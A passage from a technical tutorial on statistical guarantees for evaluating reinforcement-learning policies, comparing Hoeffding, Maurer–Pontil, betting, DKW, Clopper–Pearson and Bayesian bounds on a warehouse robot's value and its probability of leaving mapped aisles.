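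With 1,082 rollouts and s = 1, the first term is 0.097 and the second is 0.110, so the bound is about 0.21, compared with 0.45 from Hoeffding's inequality. The second term makes up more than half of the total and depends on the range of possible returns, not on their observed spread. Even if all 1,082 returns were identical, the bound would still be 0.11, because the batch could be missing a rare and very different return.

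The second term shrinks like 1/n and the first only like 1/√n, so the Maurer–Pontil bound's advantage over Hoeffding grows with the number of rollouts. To guarantee an error of at most 0.125, it needs about 2,120 rollouts if s turns out to be 1, while Hoeffding needs 14,023. But Hoeffding gives the smaller error below about 106 rollouts even when s = 1, and with any number of rollouts when s = 5.

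Scholl and colleagues mention the same weakness with few observations. When they replaced Hoeffding's bound with the Maurer–Pontil bound in their policy-improvement algorithms, the resulting policies were not significantly better. However, that experiment compared the learned policies, not the tightness of the value guarantees.

The evaluators can't know s before they run any rollouts, so they can't calculate n exactly. They can estimate s roughly from a small pilot batch and use that estimate to choose n for the main batch. If s turns out to be larger than expected, the guarantee is still valid, but its error bound is larger.

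### Intervals from betting

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the policy.

Take the candidate value v = 5. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the returns will average more than 5. After each return G, the gambler's money is multiplied by

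1 + λ(G − v)/R,

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true value really is 5, this factor has an expectation of 1, so the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it has grown to 40 units after n rollouts is then at most 1/40 = 0.025. A gambler who does reach 40 units has strong evidence against v = 5. The confidence interval consists of all candidates against which the gambler has not made that much money.

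The five returns in the previous section were 6.1, 7.4, 5.8, 6.9 and 6.3. With λ = 1, they multiply the gambler's money by 1.11, 1.24, 1.08, 1.19 and 1.13, roughly doubling it. A gambler who doesn't know in advance whether the true value lies above or below 5 can put half the money on each side, and the winning half must grow 80-fold to rule out 5. If later returns looked like the first five, that would take 32 rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality needs 98 rollouts to rule out 5, which is 1.5 below the average return.

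The gambler may change λ between rollouts, but must set it before seeing the return it applies to. The gambler can bet more aggressively when the returns vary little, so the method adapts to the data without needing a separate variance estimate afterwards.

Hoeffding's proof can also be described as a betting game. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gambler's money is multiplied by exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8), where X is the scaled return and m the scaled candidate. When the candidate is correct, the expectation of this factor is at most 1 and usually less, so the gambler usually loses money on average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this loss by making the game exactly fair. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) also treats the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting.

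The best betting intervals have no closed formula, so a computer has to find them by testing a grid of candidates. The same paper offers a simpler version with a formula. For 1,082 rollouts with a standard deviation of 1, it gives an error of about 0.12 when the evaluators cap the bets at the suggested default of 1/2. As n grows, its error approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), while Maurer and Pontil's approaches σ√(2 ln(4/δ)/n). At δ = 0.025 the first is only 7% smaller, so most of the gain comes at moderate sample sizes, where the range term still matters.

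The result can depend on the order of the rollouts, so the evaluators should process them in the order they ran. Shuffling them until the interval looks narrow would void the guarantee. Reporting the narrowest of several intervals would also void it, unless the evaluators had divided δ among them.

Many betting rules aim to do nearly as well as the best constant bet. *STaR-Bets* (2025) argues that this is the wrong goal when the number of observations is fixed, and builds on an older strategy by Thomas Cover for outcomes of 0 or 1. Betting intervals can also stay valid at every stopping time, which helps evaluators who want to check results as they arrive.

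### A middle course that ignores the variance

For a fixed number of runs, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend another method in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the whole observed distribution of returns. With 1,082 rollouts and δ = 0.025, the observed fraction of returns below a threshold is within 4.5 percentage points of the true probability for all thresholds simultaneously.

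To get a lower bound on the value, the evaluators replace the highest 4.5% of the returns with 0 and take the average. For an upper bound, they replace the lowest 4.5% with 10. If the returns form a bell curve around 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the bounds are 0.39 below and 0.25 above the original average.

The resulting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as narrow as half its width. On 44 benchmark problems, Hoeffding's intervals were 1.72 times as wide on average. The method had an advantage on those problems because their known upper limits on the reward were very loose. The experiments did not include Maurer–Pontil or betting intervals, which are narrower for returns like those of the warehouse. But the method is easy to program, and the same calculation bounds the probability that a return falls below any chosen level.

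### When the normal approximation misleads

Many evaluators use none of these and report the average plus or minus z·s/√n, where z comes from the normal distribution. For an error probability of 0.025, z is 2.24.

| Method | Distance from the average, for 1,082 rollouts and s = 1 | Valid for every return distribution on 0 to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.45 | Yes |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, bell-shaped returns | 0.39 below, 0.25 above | Yes |
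| Maurer–Pontil | 0.21 | Yes |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, simple formula | About 0.12 | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 0.07 | No |

The normal approximation gives the narrowest interval because it assumes that the average of n returns is normally distributed. The central limit theorem guarantees this only as n goes to infinity. The n needed in practice depends on the distribution of returns, and rare, extreme returns can make it very large.

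Budde and colleagues give an example in which a run yields a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is 1. They calculated 95% normal intervals from batches of 500 runs. These intervals contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because the large reward never appears in about 61% of batches. Every observation in those batches is 0, so the sample standard deviation is also 0 and the interval is the single point 0.

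The penalty of 10,000 per exit, considered earlier for the warehouse, causes the same problem. If a batch of 500 rollouts contains no exit and s = 1, the normal approximation gives an error of about 0.1, but with an exit probability of 0.001 the average is about 10 too high. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 660 for the same batch. This bound is correct but too wide to be useful, and evaluators can see from it that 500 rollouts are not enough.

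When returns stay between 0 and 10, the damage is smaller. Suppose a rollout returns 7, except that with probability 0.002 the robot tips over at once and gets 0. The true value is 6.986. In about 11% of evaluations with 1,082 rollouts, every return is 7 and the normal interval is the single point 7. The statement is therefore false more than four times as often as it should be, although the error is only 0.014. Evaluators who care only about value may not mind, but they would be misled if they took the zero-width interval as evidence that the robot never tips over.

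For ordinary returns, the normal approximation is often close. Budde and colleagues also tested it on their 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 runs per interval and 5,000 repetitions per problem. The 95% normal intervals contained the true value 94.6% of the time on average, but coverage was significantly too low on 10 problems and fell to 90.8% on the worst. Using Student's t-distribution instead made almost no difference. Hoeffding's intervals contained the true value practically every time, so they were much wider than necessary.

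A correction for finite samples rarely helps at these sample sizes. Mern and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search*, add 0.4748/n to the error probability, based on the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from normal. The theorem's standard form gives a larger limit of 0.4748ρ/√n, where ρ is the expected cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³. This ratio is never below 1 and is large for skewed returns. With 1,082 rollouts, the correction is at least 0.0144, which exceeds the error probability of 0.0125 allowed on each side. For an outcome that occurs once in a thousand rollouts, ρ is about 32 and the correction is 0.46.

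Bootstrap intervals have a similar problem, since resampling can't produce a return that never occurred. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such intervals for policy values. When the data came from the policy under evaluation, a bootstrap based on a learned model often gave shorter intervals than its competitors, with coverage close to the intended 90% or 95%. When the data came from another policy, its intervals were still much shorter, but they could miss the true value too often if the two policies differed greatly. With 100 repetitions per setting, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not to confirm a 95% guarantee.

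A normal or bootstrap interval is therefore reasonable for comparing early versions of a policy, when a wrong answer would do little harm. Evaluators should use a method that holds for every distribution when someone else will rely on the result. Of these methods, betting intervals are usually the best choice, and Hoeffding is the easiest to check by hand.

### Choosing between two actions

Sometimes the evaluators only need to know whether the robot should turn into the main aisle or wait at the packing station for the aisle to clear, not the value of each action. The number of rollouts they need then depends on the gap Δ between the two action-values.

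Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, derive it from Hoeffding's inequality. If the better action comes out worse, then its average must be at least Δ/2 too low or the other action's average at least Δ/2 too high. Each of these has probability at most exp(−nΔ²/(2R²)) with n rollouts per action, so the probability of a wrong choice is at most

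2 exp(−nΔ²/(2R²)).

For an error probability of 0.025, a gap of 1 requires 877 rollouts per action, a gap of 0.5 requires 3,506, and a gap of 0.1 requires 87,641. Close choices therefore need far more rollouts than clear ones, even though a wrong decision matters least when the actions are nearly equal. It therefore makes sense to fix the smallest gap that matters before starting. If the evaluators don't care about differences below 0.5, they can run 3,506 rollouts per action and choose the action with the higher average. If the true gap is smaller than 0.5, they may choose the wrong action, but they lose less than 0.5.

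The true gap is unknown, so Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis also give a rule based on the observed one. For a single state with two actions, the robot switches to the action that looks better if the observed gap is at least R√(2 ln(4/δ)/n), and otherwise keeps its current policy. With 1,082 rollouts per action, the threshold is 0.97.

Pairing the rollouts can make the comparison more efficient. The evaluators run both actions with the same random draws, so that the same people walk through the same aisles, and record the difference between the two returns. Much of the randomness the two runs share cancels out, and the pairs remain independent of one another. Pairing hardly narrows the Hoeffding interval, because the difference can still range from −10 to 10, but it narrows the Maurer–Pontil and betting intervals if the differences vary less than the returns do.

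The two researchers wanted to improve a policy at many states at once. In early experiments, they found that most of the computation went to states where the actions were equally good or nearly so. They compared two ways of distributing rollouts over a grid of states. FIXED runs the same number at every state. COUNT goes through the states in rounds and drops a state as soon as its observed gap passes the threshold, leaving the remaining rollouts for harder choices.

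They report that COUNT reduces the number of rollouts by a factor of about 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss of value. That seems too optimistic, because the sum in their derivation gives that factor only if states with small gaps are very rare. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero, the factor is about 1/ε, which is still a large saving when ε is small. In a companion study they tested COUNT and several more elaborate methods, and all did better than FIXED, sometimes by a factor of ten. But the error probability they state for COUNT needs a further correction. COUNT checks its threshold after every round, and Hoeffding's inequality covers only a single check at a number of rollouts chosen in advance.

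## Bounding the exit probability when no rollout left the region

Suppose the warehouse robot stays in the mapped aisles in all 1,000 rollouts. The observed exit fraction is zero, but a robot that leaves the aisles once in 10,000 runs would also have no exits in 1,000 rollouts about 90% of the time. The evaluators therefore need an upper limit on the exit probability p, and the usual approximate intervals don't provide one. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, warns that these methods fail when no adverse event occurs. The normal interval failed in the same way in the previous section, when every observation was 0.

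An exact limit takes only a few lines of algebra. One rollout stays inside the region with probability 1−p, so n independent rollouts all stay inside with probability

(1−p)^n.

This probability falls as p rises. Let p* be the exit probability at which it equals δ:

(1−p*)^n = δ, so p* = 1−δ^(1/n).

If no rollout exits the region, the evaluators claim that p ≤ p*, which is the zero-failure bound. This claim is false only if p > p*, and in that case the probability that no rollout exits is below δ. The evaluators therefore make a false claim with probability less than δ, whatever the true exit probability p is.

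For 1,000 rollouts with no exits and δ = 0.05, p* is 0.00299, so at 95% confidence the robot leaves the aisles in at most about three runs in a thousand.

There is a shortcut for small p. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1−p*) = ln(1/δ)/n, and −ln(1−p) is always slightly larger than p, so

p* < ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which rounds up to 3, so the limit after n clean trials is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The numerator becomes 3.7 for δ = 0.025, 4.6 for δ = 0.01 and 6.9 for δ = 0.001. The shortcut always gives a slightly larger number than the exact formula, so it is safe for any n. With 10 rollouts it gives 0.30 instead of 0.26, and with 30 it gives 0.100 instead of 0.095.

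The same calculation works for any outcome that either happens or doesn't. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use it in training a language model to say "I don't know" when a question is beyond it. The model generates 16 answers to each question, and the training rewards abstention if none of them is correct. The 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a correct answer is then 17.1%. The limit would be 31.2% with eight answers and 4.6% with 64. A question that the model gets right one time in ten would produce 16 wrong answers about 19% of the time, so the training will sometimes reward abstention on questions the model can answer. Huang and colleagues accept this as a compromise because generating more answers takes more computation.

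### Where the rule of three comes from

The exact limit goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Statisticians of the time usually reported an estimate with a probable or standard error. Clopper and Pearson instead calculated two limits for a proportion, set so that the true proportion lies between them in a chosen percentage of repeated samples. The zero-failure bound is their upper limit for a count of zero. They also drew charts for planning sample size.

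The short formula came much later. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and to "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The article discussed surgeons with perfect records and airlines without a fatal accident.

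One of its examples concerns a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before taking images. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The lack of reactions is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would also cause none in 167 patients about 78% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier, doctors would need 1,996 patients without a reaction.

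In the 1990s, as keyhole surgery spread, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended "Hanley's simple formula" to anyone who reads or writes such a report. They restrict it to series of more than 30 patients. The formula's upper limit is still valid for smaller series, but the exact calculation gives a noticeably lower one.

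### Why the Hoeffding bound is so much larger

The Hoeffding inequality also gives an upper limit on the exit probability p when no rollout exits. An exit indicator is 0 or 1, so its range is 1, and the one-sided inequality gives p ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, the two limits compare as follows.

| Rollouts, none with an exit | Zero-failure bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.122 |
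| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.012 |

Ten times as many rollouts make the zero-failure bound ten times smaller, but they reduce the Hoeffding bound only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The probability that all n rollouts stay in the region is (1−p)^n, which is about exp(−np) for small p. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit on p because it replaces this probability with the larger quantity exp(−2np²). Setting np equal to ln(1/δ) gives a limit proportional to 1/n, while setting 2np² equal to ln(1/δ) gives one proportional to 1/√n.

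Hoeffding's exponent is weaker because his lemma allows for the largest possible variance. For an indicator this is 1/4, which occurs only when the exit probability is 1/2. When the exit probability is 0.003, the variance is also about 0.003, more than 80 times smaller. The inequality therefore allows for larger fluctuations than rare exits can produce. After 100 rollouts with no exits, it does not exclude an exit probability of 0.12, although a robot with that exit probability would complete 100 rollouts without exiting only about three times in a million.

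Other methods from the previous section give tighter limits. With 1,000 rollouts and no exits, Maurer and Pontil's bound gives a limit of 0.0086, almost three times the exact limit. The sample standard deviation is 0, so only the bound's second term remains, and the limit shrinks like 1/n.

A betting argument can reproduce the exact limit. To test a candidate exit probability v, a gambler starts with one unit and bets everything on each rollout staying inside the region. At fair odds, each clean rollout multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1−v), and the first exit reduces it to zero. After n clean rollouts the gambler has (1−v)^(−n) units, which reaches 1/δ exactly when v reaches p*. But after one exit the gambler has nothing left to bet and learns nothing from later rollouts, so the strategy is a poor choice if exits are likely.

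Hoeffding himself also proved a sharper inequality that takes the mean into account, and for a clean batch it gives (1−p)^n exactly.

### How many clean rollouts to plan for

To show that p is at most some limit p₀, the evaluators solve (1−p₀)^n ≤ δ for n:

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1−p₀)).

| Limit on the exit probability | 95% confidence | 97.5% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 72 | 135 |
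| 0.01 | 299 | 368 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,688 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 36,887 | 69,075 |

Lowering the bound on the exit probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rollouts. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many, though it makes the error probability fifty times smaller.

The warehouse evaluators reserved an error probability of 0.025 for the exit bound. To show that p is at most 0.0125, which would mean exits could shift the expected return by at most 0.125, they would need 294 clean rollouts. With Hoeffding's inequality they would need about 11,800, some 40 times as many, because the ratio of the two exponents is np/(2np²) = 1/(2p).

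The evaluators have already planned 1,082 rollouts to estimate the action-value. If none of those exits, they can claim p ≤ 0.0034 without running any more. The value estimate therefore determines the batch size when the target bound on p is 0.01, and the exit bound needs no extra rollouts. If the target is 0.0001, the exit bound determines the batch size, and the value estimate will be far more precise than they asked for.

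### When some rollouts do exit

One exit among 1,000 rollouts rules out the zero-failure bound, but not an exact limit. If the number of exits is X and the evaluators observe k, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit u is the exit probability at which k or fewer exits would have probability δ:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n,i) uⁱ (1−u)^(n−i) = δ, where i runs from 0 to k.

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rollouts exit. For k = 0 the sum is just (1−u)^n, and u is the zero-failure bound.

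The proof extends the earlier one. The limit grows with k, so the claim is false only when k is at most j, the largest count whose limit is below the true p. If the exit probability equaled the limit for j exits, a count of j or less would have probability δ. The true p is larger than that limit, so such a count is less likely, and the claim is false with probability below δ.

At 95% confidence the limit is about 4.7/n for one exit and 6.3/n for two. For 1,000 rollouts:

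| Exits | Observed fraction | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 4.9% |

The first exit raises the limit by more than half, which gives evaluators a strong incentive to dismiss the exit as a simulator fault. It therefore makes sense to write down what counts as a fault before the runs.

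The equation for u has no simple solution when k is above 0, but any spreadsheet can compute u as the 1−δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. Evaluators should check whether their software reports a one-sided or a two-sided interval. A standard two-sided 95% interval allows an error of 2.5% on each side, so for 100 clean rollouts its upper end is 3.6% instead of the one-sided 3.0%. The lower end is always 0 for a clean batch, so the 2.5% allowed on that side does not tighten the interval.

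Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries*, build this limit into a route planner. Their simulated vehicle must pass installations that may fire homing projectiles at it. For each candidate sequence of control policies, the planner simulates 256 runs, counts the failures and calculates the exact 95% limit on the failure probability. It discards the candidate if the limit exceeds 0.5. With no failures, the limit is 1.2%. A candidate can pass with up to 114 failures, an observed rate of 44.5%, which is about five percentage points below the threshold. The guarantee holds for a single candidate fixed in advance, not for the best of many.

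A plan that requires zero exits can reject a good robot. If the true exit probability is 0.002, about one-sixth of the 0.0125 target, the chance that all 294 rollouts stay in the region is only 56%. The evaluators can allow for one or two exits if they run more rollouts.

| Exits allowed | Rollouts needed for p ≤ 0.0125 at 97.5% confidence | Chance that a robot with p = 0.002 passes |
|---|---|---|
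| 0 | 294 | 56% |
| 1 | 444 | 78% |
| 2 | 576 | 89% |

A robot with an exit probability above 0.0125 passes each of these tests with probability at most 2.5%. The evaluators have to pick one test before they start, because starting with 294 rollouts and extending to 444 after an exit would give such a robot a second chance to pass.

Clopper–Pearson limits are conservative because the count is a whole number, so the limit can take only certain values. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the smallest possible upper limit is 0.0295, so a robot with p = 0.02 never exceeds it. A robot with p = 0.045 exceeds the limit only when no rollout exits, which happens 1% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats the choice between exact and approximate intervals as a trade-off, and mentions that some regulators insist on exact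 ones because their error probability can never exceed its stated value. It also points out that most statistical models only approximate reality, but the binomial distribution is often an exact description of a count. If the rollouts are independent and have the same exit probability, the number of exits is exactly binomial.

### Why no method gives a smaller limit without further assumptions

After 1,000 rollouts with no exits, about 0.003 is the smallest upper limit on the exit probability that a rule using only the exit count can give with a 95% guarantee.

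To prove this, suppose that a rule gives the bound p ≤ u after n clean rollouts, with u smaller than p*. If a policy's exit probability q lies between u and p*, its rollouts are all clean with probability (1−q)^n, which is larger than δ because q is smaller than p*. The bound is false whenever this happens, so the rule's guarantee fails for this policy.

Suppose the rule is to claim p ≤ 0.001 after 1,000 rollouts with no exits. A robot with p just above 0.001 will pass about 37% of the time, so the claim has a confidence level of about 63%, regardless of the level the evaluators report.

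Other parts of the record, such as the returns or the robot's distance from the edge of the aisles, don't by themselves reveal more about the exit probability. A second robot could behave exactly like the first, except that with probability q a hidden fault drives it straight into an unmapped bay. Its clean rollouts would look just like the first robot's, so no analysis of a clean batch can tell the two apart.

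A rule could still claim a smaller limit after some clean batches than after others, depending on their details. For the second robot, however, those details carry no information about the fault, so the rule would in effect choose its limit at random. In the extreme case, a rule that ignores the rollouts and claims p = 0 one time in twenty, and p ≤ 1 otherwise, also has an error probability of at most 5%.

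To get a smaller limit, evaluators need an assumption that rules out the second robot, and they need evidence for that assumption. For example, if they know that the robot must spend several steps near the edge of an aisle before it can reach an unmapped bay, then rollouts that never come near an edge are stronger evidence that the exit probability is low.

### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluators believe about p before the rollouts, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that p is below any chosen value, which a confidence limit can't provide.

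The simplest prior is uniform and treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean rollouts, Bayes' rule multiplies it by (1−p)^n, and rescaling gives the density

(n+1)(1−p)^n.

The posterior probability that p is at most u is therefore 1−(1−u)^(n+1), and setting this to 0.95 gives u = 1−0.05^(1/(n+1)). This is the same as the zero-failure bound for n+1 clean rollouts. It is approximately 3/(n+1), a formula that Winkler and colleagues take from a 1997 article by Jovanovic and Levy. For the 167 patients, 3/(n+1) gives 1.786% and 3/n gives 1.796%.

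The close agreement makes the prior look harmless, but other reasonable priors give quite different answers. Most analysts choose from the beta family, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1). A Beta(a, b) prior carries about as much information as a exits in a+b earlier rollouts. After n clean rollouts it becomes Beta(a, b+n), with an expected exit probability of a/(a+b+n). For 1,000 clean rollouts:

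| Prior | Expected exit probability afterwards | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.01% | 0.058% |
| Beta(1, 9,000) | 0.01% | 0.030% |

Statisticians use both of the first two priors to express ignorance, yet the resulting limits differ by a factor of 1.6. Winkler and colleagues show that a small enough a brings the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They also doubt that such symmetric priors express ignorance. Under each, p has a probability of one-half of being above 0.5. For a new contrast agent, that would mean an even chance that it harms most patients, which no radiologist believes.

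The prior has so much influence because rollouts without an exit increase only b. The parameter a keeps the value the evaluators chose, and both the expected exit probability and the limit depend heavily on it. With 50 exits in 1,000 rollouts, the first two priors would give a = 51 and a = 50.5, and the difference would hardly matter.

The prior can almost entirely determine the bound. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 50% chance that the robot cannot leave the aisles, and spread the other 50% uniformly over all values of p. After n clean rollouts, the probability that p is exactly zero is (n+1)/(n+2). This reaches 95% after only 18 rollouts, at which point the 95% upper limit on p is 0.

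Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they know. For the new contrast agent, they set the expected risk at 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, and assume a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, which gives a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. When they keep the prior expected risk at 0.15% and vary the strength of the prior widely, the limit never exceeds 0.4%.

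Those results show that outside knowledge can matter more than data from 167 patients, but also that it is hard to put into a formula. The fitted prior gives a probability of about one-half to risks below one in 700 million. Neither of the two judgements behind the prior requires so much weight near zero. That weight comes from the shape of the beta distribution when a is very small, and it accounts for much of the reduction in the limit.

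For a decision within one organisation, a carefully chosen prior can be better than ignoring what is already known. But when someone else will rely on the result, the people who built the robot shouldn't be able to lower the limit by being confident in their own work. The evaluators can report the zero-failure bound first, then any Bayesian limit with its prior. Outsiders can easily judge a Beta(1, b) prior because it acts exactly like b additional clean rollouts. Anyone who uses Beta(1, 9,000) after 1,000 rollouts has to explain what evidence is equivalent to another 9,000 clean ones.

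### How to read the limit

Reading "p ≤ 0.003 at 95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the robot's exit probability is at most 0.003 requires a prior, because the probability that a robot meets this bound depends on how common good and bad robots are.

Suppose a company tests 10,000 policies with 1,000 rollouts each, and that 9,900 of them have an exit probability of 0.004 while the other 100 never exit. A policy with an exit probability of 0.004 has a 1.8% chance of completing all its rollouts without an exit, so about 180 of the 9,900 pass along with the 100 that never exit. For each policy, the chance that the company makes a false claim is below 5%, but about 64% of the policies that pass exit more often than the company claims. The company can estimate this share only if it knows something about the policies it started with.

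The limit allows an exit rate of up to three in a thousand runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot leaves the region, so the limit doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the policy is "safe". It applies only to runs that start at the packing station and last H steps.

The limit isn't an estimate of p either. A tester who saw no falls in 10,000 episodes of the simulated humanoid described earlier could correctly claim a fall probability of at most 0.0003, which is 33 times the true rate of one in 110,000. If the tester treated 0.0003 as an estimate and ran another 10,000 episodes to collect falls, they would expect three falls, but the true expected number is 0.09.

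Using an upper limit as the estimate of a rate can understate a danger. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Treating that limit as the actual rate gives Casey only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. A rate of zero would make the disorder certain, while the expected rate of 1 in 14,000 from an informative prior gives a probability of 5.3%.

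Evaluators can make a similar mistake when they compare policies. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* considers a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. The risk is clearly low but not zero, and the hospital may want a single number to compare with other options. The paper argues against using the rule of three for this, because decision-makers would be mixing methods. Suppose robot A exits once in 1,000 rollouts and robot B never does. Comparing A's observed fraction of 0.1% with B's rule-of-three limit of 0.3% would make B look three times worse, even though it never exited. Comparing the two upper limits, 0.47% for A and 0.30% for B, at least puts the robots in the right order.

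The same paper warns that combining several such limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic. Suppose a delivery has ten stages, and the evaluators test each stage separately with 1,000 rollouts, all clean. Adding the ten 95% limits gives 3%. But if every stage had an exit probability of 0.3%, the chance of ten clean batches would be about one in ten trillion. Bounding the sum of the exit probabilities directly gives a much lower limit. If S is that sum and n is 1,000, the probability that all ten batches are clean is at most exp(−nS). By the same argument as for a single batch, S is at most ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

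## Combining the two bounds into one guarantee on value

If none of the 1,082 planned rollouts leaves the mapped aisles, the evaluators can claim that the average return is within 0.45 of the expected return of a rollout, and that the exit probability p is at most 0.0034. Each claim has an error probability of 0.025. From the two claims together, the evaluators can also conclude that the average return is a good estimate for versions of the robot they have never run, as long as those versions behave the same way inside the aisles.

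For example, the tested robot keeps driving when it enters an unmapped bay, and the engineers want it to stop and call for help instead. The rollouts contain no information about either behaviour, because none of them reached an unmapped bay. But if the robot almost never enters one, the change can't affect its value much.

### The first-exit argument

Let π be the tested policy, and let π′ be any policy that chooses actions with the same probabilities as π in every state of the region. Both start in s with action a. Let T be the first step at which the robot reaches a state outside the region, or infinity if it never does.

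1. Before step T, both policies choose among the same actions with the same probabilities, and the warehouse responds in the same way. The run up to and including the first outside state therefore has the same distribution under both.
2. The rewards before step T contribute equally to the two action-values, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other.
3. What remains is the value of the first outside state, discounted by γ^T. If v^π(x) is the expected return from state x under π, and S_T is the first outside state, then q^π(s,a) − q^π′(s,a) = E[γ^T (v^π(S_T) − v^π′(S_T))].
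4. Both values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the two action-values differ by at most E[γ^T]/(1−γ).
5. With probability p the robot exits before the horizon, and then γ^T is at most 1. Otherwise T is at least H, and γ^T is at most γ^H. So E[γ^T] is at most p + γ^H.

The result is

|q^π(s,a) − q^π′(s,a)| ≤ (p + γ^H)/(1−γ).

With p = 0.0034 and rollouts of 68 steps, the right-hand side is 0.042. Changing what the robot does outside the aisles can therefore change its value from the packing station by at most 0.042. If the engineers care only about return, their effort is better spent elsewhere.

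The inequality holds for infinitely many policies at once without adding to the error probability. A union bound usually adds error probability for each additional claim, but here only one claim depends on the sampled rollouts, namely that p is at most 0.0034. If that claim is true, the inequality follows for every π′ by arithmetic.

The argument applies only if the two policies agree exactly inside the region. A retrained robot that chooses differently at only 1% of its steps fails this condition and would still deviate somewhere in about half of all 68-step runs.

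### How planners came to use the argument

Exploration algorithms from around 2000, such as E³ and R-max, already divided states into known and unknown. A state counted as known once the agent had tried its actions often enough to predict their results.

Yin and colleagues use a similar division for planning with a simulator. Their planner improves a policy in rounds, and its value estimates are reliable only for state-action pairs that resemble those in its core set. To prove that the final policy is good, they imagine a second planner that starts from the same policy but is given the true action-values wherever the first planner's estimates are unreliable. Earlier theory guarantees that this second planner finds a good policy, because its values are accurate everywhere. If no rollout leaves the region where the first planner's estimates are reliable, the second planner never uses the true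 values, so the two planners behave identically.

In a deterministic environment, a single rollout that stays in the safe region is enough to rule out exits, since every repetition would follow the same path. When outcomes are random, a batch of rollouts with no exits shows only that exits are rare, so the proof must also compare the two planners' runs step by step.

Lemma 4.2 of Weisz and colleagues guarantees that the average return is an accurate value estimate for every deterministic policy that agrees with π inside the region. This includes a policy that follows π inside and acts optimally outside, even though its actions outside are unknown. The proof uses this policy to compare the planner's policy with the best possible one.

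The broader guarantee also reduces the number of simulator calls. Yin and colleagues' planner restarts its rounds of improvement after every exit. Weisz and colleagues' planner changes a policy only in states that have just joined the region. The revised policy agrees with the old one on the old region, so the planner can keep its earlier estimates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of calls then grows in proportion to the number of features d instead of d².

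*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) extends the guarantee to randomized policies. Its planner maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward, which can represent safety, above a threshold.

### Inside the subroutine

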